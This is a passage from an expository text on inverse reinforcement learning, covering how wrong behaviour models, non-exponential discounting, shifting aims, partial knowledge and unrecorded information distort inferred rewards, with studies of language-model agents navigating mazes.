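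The observer has a correct map and assumes the walker does too. She models him as Boltzmann-rational with λ = 1 and a reward of −1 per minute, and she thinks the station and the pub are equally likely goals. When he sets off along the canal, her probability for the station drops from 0.50 to 0.02, because a well-informed walker heading for the station would go through the park 98% of the time. When he walks straight on at the junction, that probability rises to 0.98 (ignoring the option of turning back). She ends up with the right goal, but if she had needed an answer when he set off, she would have confidently chosen the pub.

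Her estimate of the reward doesn't recover in this way. Suppose she knows that he is going to the station and sees him take the canal path on 50 mornings out of 50. To explain this, she has to add a dislike x of the park to her model, which then gives the canal path a probability of 1/(1 + exp(4 − x)). The probability of 50 canal walks in a row reaches one half only when x is about 8.3, and each further canal walk raises her estimate. She concludes that he dislikes the park as much as 8 extra minutes of walking. The city might then install better lighting in the park, although he only needs a sign on the gate.

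If he planned with the map in his head, that would explain his behaviour on the same 50 mornings without any dislike of the park. Inference depends on the dynamics the agent believes in, and the observer rarely has a record of those.

### Which wrong models do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked how wrong a behaviour model can be before it misleads the observer. Suppose the agent turns its reward into behaviour by rule g, but the observer assumes rule f and infers a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under f. Roughly, f is *robust* to g if any reward inferred this way is close enough to the true one, whatever the true one is. The full definition, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also requires that f can produce any behaviour that g can,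 and that the inferred reward would be close enough if f were correct.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two rewards are "close enough". The weaker standard requires only that they have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires that they rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the observer can't compute the best policy and has to compare imperfect ones.

By the stricter standard, the temperature is the only thing that can be wrong in either version of the soft-optimal agent, because a wrong temperature only rescales the reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This holds even if the true temperature depends on the agent's reward.

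This protection disappears if the observer fixes part of the reward from outside knowledge. In the café grid, the observer knew that the café was worth 10 and that λ was 1, and she inferred that the agent's dislike of mud was m = 1. If she assumes λ = 2 instead, the gap she infers between the two routes doubles from 0.71 to 1.42, but the café's value stays at 10, so she gets m = 0.29.

By the weaker standard, Skalse and Abate find that the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates at least moderate errors, the maximum causal entropy model fewer, and strict optimality almost none. The Boltzmann-rational model is the most tolerant because it takes an agent's most frequent action in each state to be its best one. If a driver is careful at some junctions and careless at others, but at each one still takes the best turn more often than any other, the recovered reward will have the right optimal policies,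 though the sizes of the trade-offs may be wrong.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics by either standard. The later paper also measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one in the worst case.

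Suppose an observer's model of the dynamics gives an action equal chances of leading to X or Y. She can't rule out a reward of 1,000 for X and −1,000 for Y, since the two cancel on average. If the true probabilities are 51% and 49%, they no longer cancel, and the action is worth 20. Now suppose an agent gives up something for a reward 50 steps away. An observer who assumes a discount factor of γ = 0.90 when the truth is 0.91 will overestimate that reward by 74%. The first case needs enormous rewards, so an observer can exclude it by using a few features of moderate size. The second can happen with ordinary rewards, and Skalse and Abate point out that researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

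Even if a model always predicts nearly the right policy, the reward inferred with it is not, in general, guaranteed to be close to the true one. When λ = 1, an agent that gains 0.01 by going right goes right 50.25% of the time, and an agent that loses 0.01 by going right does so 49.75% of the time. The two agents behave almost identically despite having opposite rewards. The proof shows this problem only for rewards very close to zero, so it matters most for agents that are nearly indifferent to what happens.

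### Agents that put off what they planned

Many psychologists think people discount hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt) instead of the exponential γᵗ. Only exponential discounting ensures that an agent's preferences between future plans never change merely because time passes.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising on the next step costs 16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys the membership. Once it has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home instead of exercising.

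An observer who assumes exponential discounting can't explain this behaviour with the real prices, because paying 1 and then going home is worse than going straight home for any γ. She has to treat the purchase as a mistake or invent a reward for owning a membership. If she knew both costs, how the agent discounts and that it replans at each step, she could work out that the benefits were worth between 27 and 32.

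The agent's failure to foresee its change of mind is a further assumption. An agent that did foresee it would never buy the membership, so the discount function alone doesn't determine behaviour. Skalse and Abate define three behaviour models for agents with this kind of discounting and show that even an observer who has the right model generally can't infer enough about the reward to identify the optimal policy. Most of their results concern tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps, because the total hyperbolically discounted reward can otherwise be infinite.

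### Aims that shift

Suppose a mouse runs back and forth between a water spout and its nest, at opposite ends of a corridor. At the midpoint it heads each way half the time, so an observer who assumes a fixed reward concludes that it doesn't care which end it reaches. If she instead allows the mouse's goal to change after each visit, she might predict 90% of these choices, which would raise her average log-likelihood per choice from −0.69 to −0.33.

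In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) allow for such changes by writing the reward as a weighted sum of several maps of the environment, with weights that vary over time. Their method produced interpretable reward maps for two groups of mice exploring a labyrinth. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) instead divide each recording into segments and fit a separate reward to each intention. Their method predicted behaviour better than earlier methods on several sets of animal data, which suggests that the animals' aims changed in steps rather than gradually.

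Extra aims also give the observer more ways to fit noise. If she allowed a new reward for every few moves, she could explain anything, so she should choose the number of aims by how well they predict recordings she didn't use to fit them. Each reward still has its own shaping ambiguity. The recordings are therefore better evidence of when the animal changed its aim than of how much it valued each one.

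### Demonstrators who know only part of the map

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much like the short-cut example. The simulated grid has 400 cells, a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move an agent to another cell in one step. Each demonstrator knows about some of the portals and takes the best route that doesn't use the others.

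Their method replaces the behaviour model with a limit on how bad each demonstrator can be:

1. For each demonstrator, state the largest amount by which its total reward could fall short of the best possible.
2. Keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit.
3. From these, choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor.

Adding another demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards left after step 2. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy under the recovered reward, so lower values are better.

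| What the demonstrators know | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new one knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, each portal has one demonstrator who knows it and 19 who don't. Maximum entropy fits the majority's behaviour and hardly improves with more demonstrators. The method with limits can learn from the one who knows the portal, and it doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal overall.

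A constant reward would get a perfect 0 on this measure, because every policy is optimal under it. Step 3 is meant to avoid such rewards, but the score alone doesn't show that the recovered reward captures the agents' trade-offs. Someone also has to supply the limits, and one that is too strict can exclude the true reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually.

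### Information that the observer never recorded

An agent can also look irrational because it knows more than the observer. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) describe doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, an observer who models the doctors as soft-optimal with λ = 1 infers that B is better than A by log 3 (about 1.1) for every patient, and that the doctors choose the worse treatment a quarter of the time. A plan based on this reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

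The method estimates how much information would have to be missing for the decisions to be nearly optimal. It first fits one reward to all the records, then holds that reward fixed and adds separate adjustments for each patient or trip, with a penalty that keeps them small. The estimate is the average size of these adjustments.

| Task | What the learner sees | Actions matched by one reward | Matched with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
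|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two independent hidden choices | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | All but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, real records | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |
| Intensive care, real records | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |

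The navigation figures cover only the places where the hidden information matters. Within each task, hiding more useful information made the adjustments larger. In the intensive-care records, adding features that barely predict treatment to the time-only version barely changed the size of the adjustments, which was 13.6. The size therefore depends on relevant information rather than on the number of features.

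The real records are harder to interpret than the simulations because each patient's adjustments are fitted to that patient's own treatment, so they could also reflect disagreements between doctors or mistakes. If the doctors are near-optimal experts, as Benac and colleagues assume, the size of the adjustments shows how much may be missing, but it can't be used to test that assumption.

Gaps in a recording are easier to deal with, because the observer knows where they are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, Mai, Low and colleagues (2019) consider cars whose GPS signal comes and goes. They compute the likelihood of each incomplete trip directly by solving systems of linear equations, and the number of systems doesn't grow with the number of gaps.

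### Language models as agents

When the agent is a language model, researchers can set its goal, control its environment and look inside it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B text maps of mazes and asked it to reach a marked square one move at a time. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7 by 7 mazes and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 mazes. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

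A key affected the model's behaviour even in a maze with no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. An observer could represent this as a small reward for the key, but couldn't tell from the behaviour in these mazes whether getting the key is a goal or a habit.

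They also trained a small network to read the model's picture of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real maze were optimal in the decoded one. Like the station walker, the model may have been pursuing the right goal with a faulty map when it made these errors. However, some matches would occur by chance, because there are only four moves and several can be optimal at once. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one. The study supports naming the model's goal and treating the key as a distraction, but it doesn't measure a reward.

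Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate a reward in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They recorded 3,194 decisions by the same model in a single 9 by 9 maze with a key and a locked door. Their version of inverse reinforcement learning scores each state from the model's internal activity and assumes that the model prefers to move to neighbouring states with higher scores. In states left out of the fitting, it predicted 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning, but only 29.2% of those it made when forced to answer without reasoning. Guessing at random among four moves would get 25%. Always predicting the most common move might have beaten 29.2%, because the model strongly favoured some moves when it answered without reasoning.

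In a control experiment using a separate four-room maze, the same procedure predicted 45.4% of the model's own moves, but 96.0% of a planner's moves when the researchers trained the procedure on those instead. This suggests that the low scores don't come from a lack of information in the model's activity. The activity was enough to rank the moves correctly, but the model's behaviour didn't closely follow any such ranking. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still walked into it. Neither a false belief nor an unusual reward naturally explains this.

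Okcu and colleagues also used the inferred scores to measure how much value the model lost by not taking the best move given its decoded beliefs. This loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it. The drop persisted when they changed the assumed temperature, but this is a weak check because the inferred values can rescale to compensate. The result also depends on a value model that predicts fewer than half the moves. This study gives little support for attributing a particular reward to the language model, and the goal is a better guide to its behaviour. In a sample of 1,276 decisions, the move it favoured at various points during its reasoning was optimal for the task 77% of the time, although that figure counts any of several optimal moves as correct.

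### Known aims, unknown beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer could predict about an agent if she already knew what it was trying to maximise. They assume the agent has learned the true effects of its actions in its first environment and will choose whatever it believes is best in a new one. The observer still doesn't know how the agent thinks the world works outside the cases it has seen.

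In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Suppose 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure, and among them treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Another drug now gives every patient that blood pressure. The records show what each treatment does for the original 40%, but the AI could believe anything about the other 60%.

| | Success among the original 40%, as a share of all patients | Lowest overall success the AI could expect | Highest |
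|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. She could rule out treatment 0 if 90% of patients already had the new blood pressure, with the same success rates, because treatment 1 would then have an expected success of at least 0.9 and treatment 0 at most 0.55. In problems like this, she can rule out a decision when its disadvantage among the familiar cases exceeds the share of unfamiliar ones.

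Observing the agent in more environments narrows the ranges. But if the observer knows that something about the environment will change and not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision. If the agent is maximising something only correlated with the recorded outcome, the ranges widen further. These results show that knowing what an agent maximises may not be enough to predict what it will do. They don't help an observer find a goal or a reward, since she starts out knowing what the agent maximises.

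### Four tests, in order

The first test is whether the observer's model predicts behaviour she didn't use to fit it, from other drivers, trips or states. As in a test of transfer, the model should beat simple alternatives, such as the most frequent action, a cloned policy and the shortest route to the goal. Beating them doesn't prove that the reward is right. For example, after 50 mornings by the canal, a reward that includes the invented dislike of the park predicts the 51st almost perfectly.

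She should then fit other behaviour models to the same data, with a different discount factor, a mistaken map, changing aims or fixed habits like those of the actors in GRAIL. If they all fit about equally well and all put the value of a driver's minute near 40 cents, she can use that figure. If their estimates differ, choosing the simplest model won't necessarily help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning the reward and the behaviour model together from one set of behaviour always allows degenerate solutions, even with a preference for simplicity. For instance, an agent that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward.

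The third test is to change the layout so that the remaining explanations predict different behaviour. For the station walker, the observer could put up a sign saying that the gate is open. If he believes the sign and goes through the park the next day, he never had the strong dislike that the observer inferred. Rotating a maze is a much weaker test of whether an agent plans ahead, because a simple rule like "move towards the goal unless there is a wall" works equally well in the rotated maze. The useless key was a better test because a planner would ignore it.

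Finally, the observer can choose a reward herself, simulate agents that have it, and check whether her method recovers it. The simulation should use the same environment and number of demonstrations as the real study. She should begin with agents that behave exactly as the method assumes. If the method can't recover their reward, up to the changes that behaviour can't reveal, it won't work on real agents either. She can then add the flaws that the earlier tests failed to rule out. If she simulates a walker who doesn't mind the park but thinks the gate is locked, her method will again estimate a dislike worth more than 8 minutes, and she will know that such an estimate may come from a false belief.
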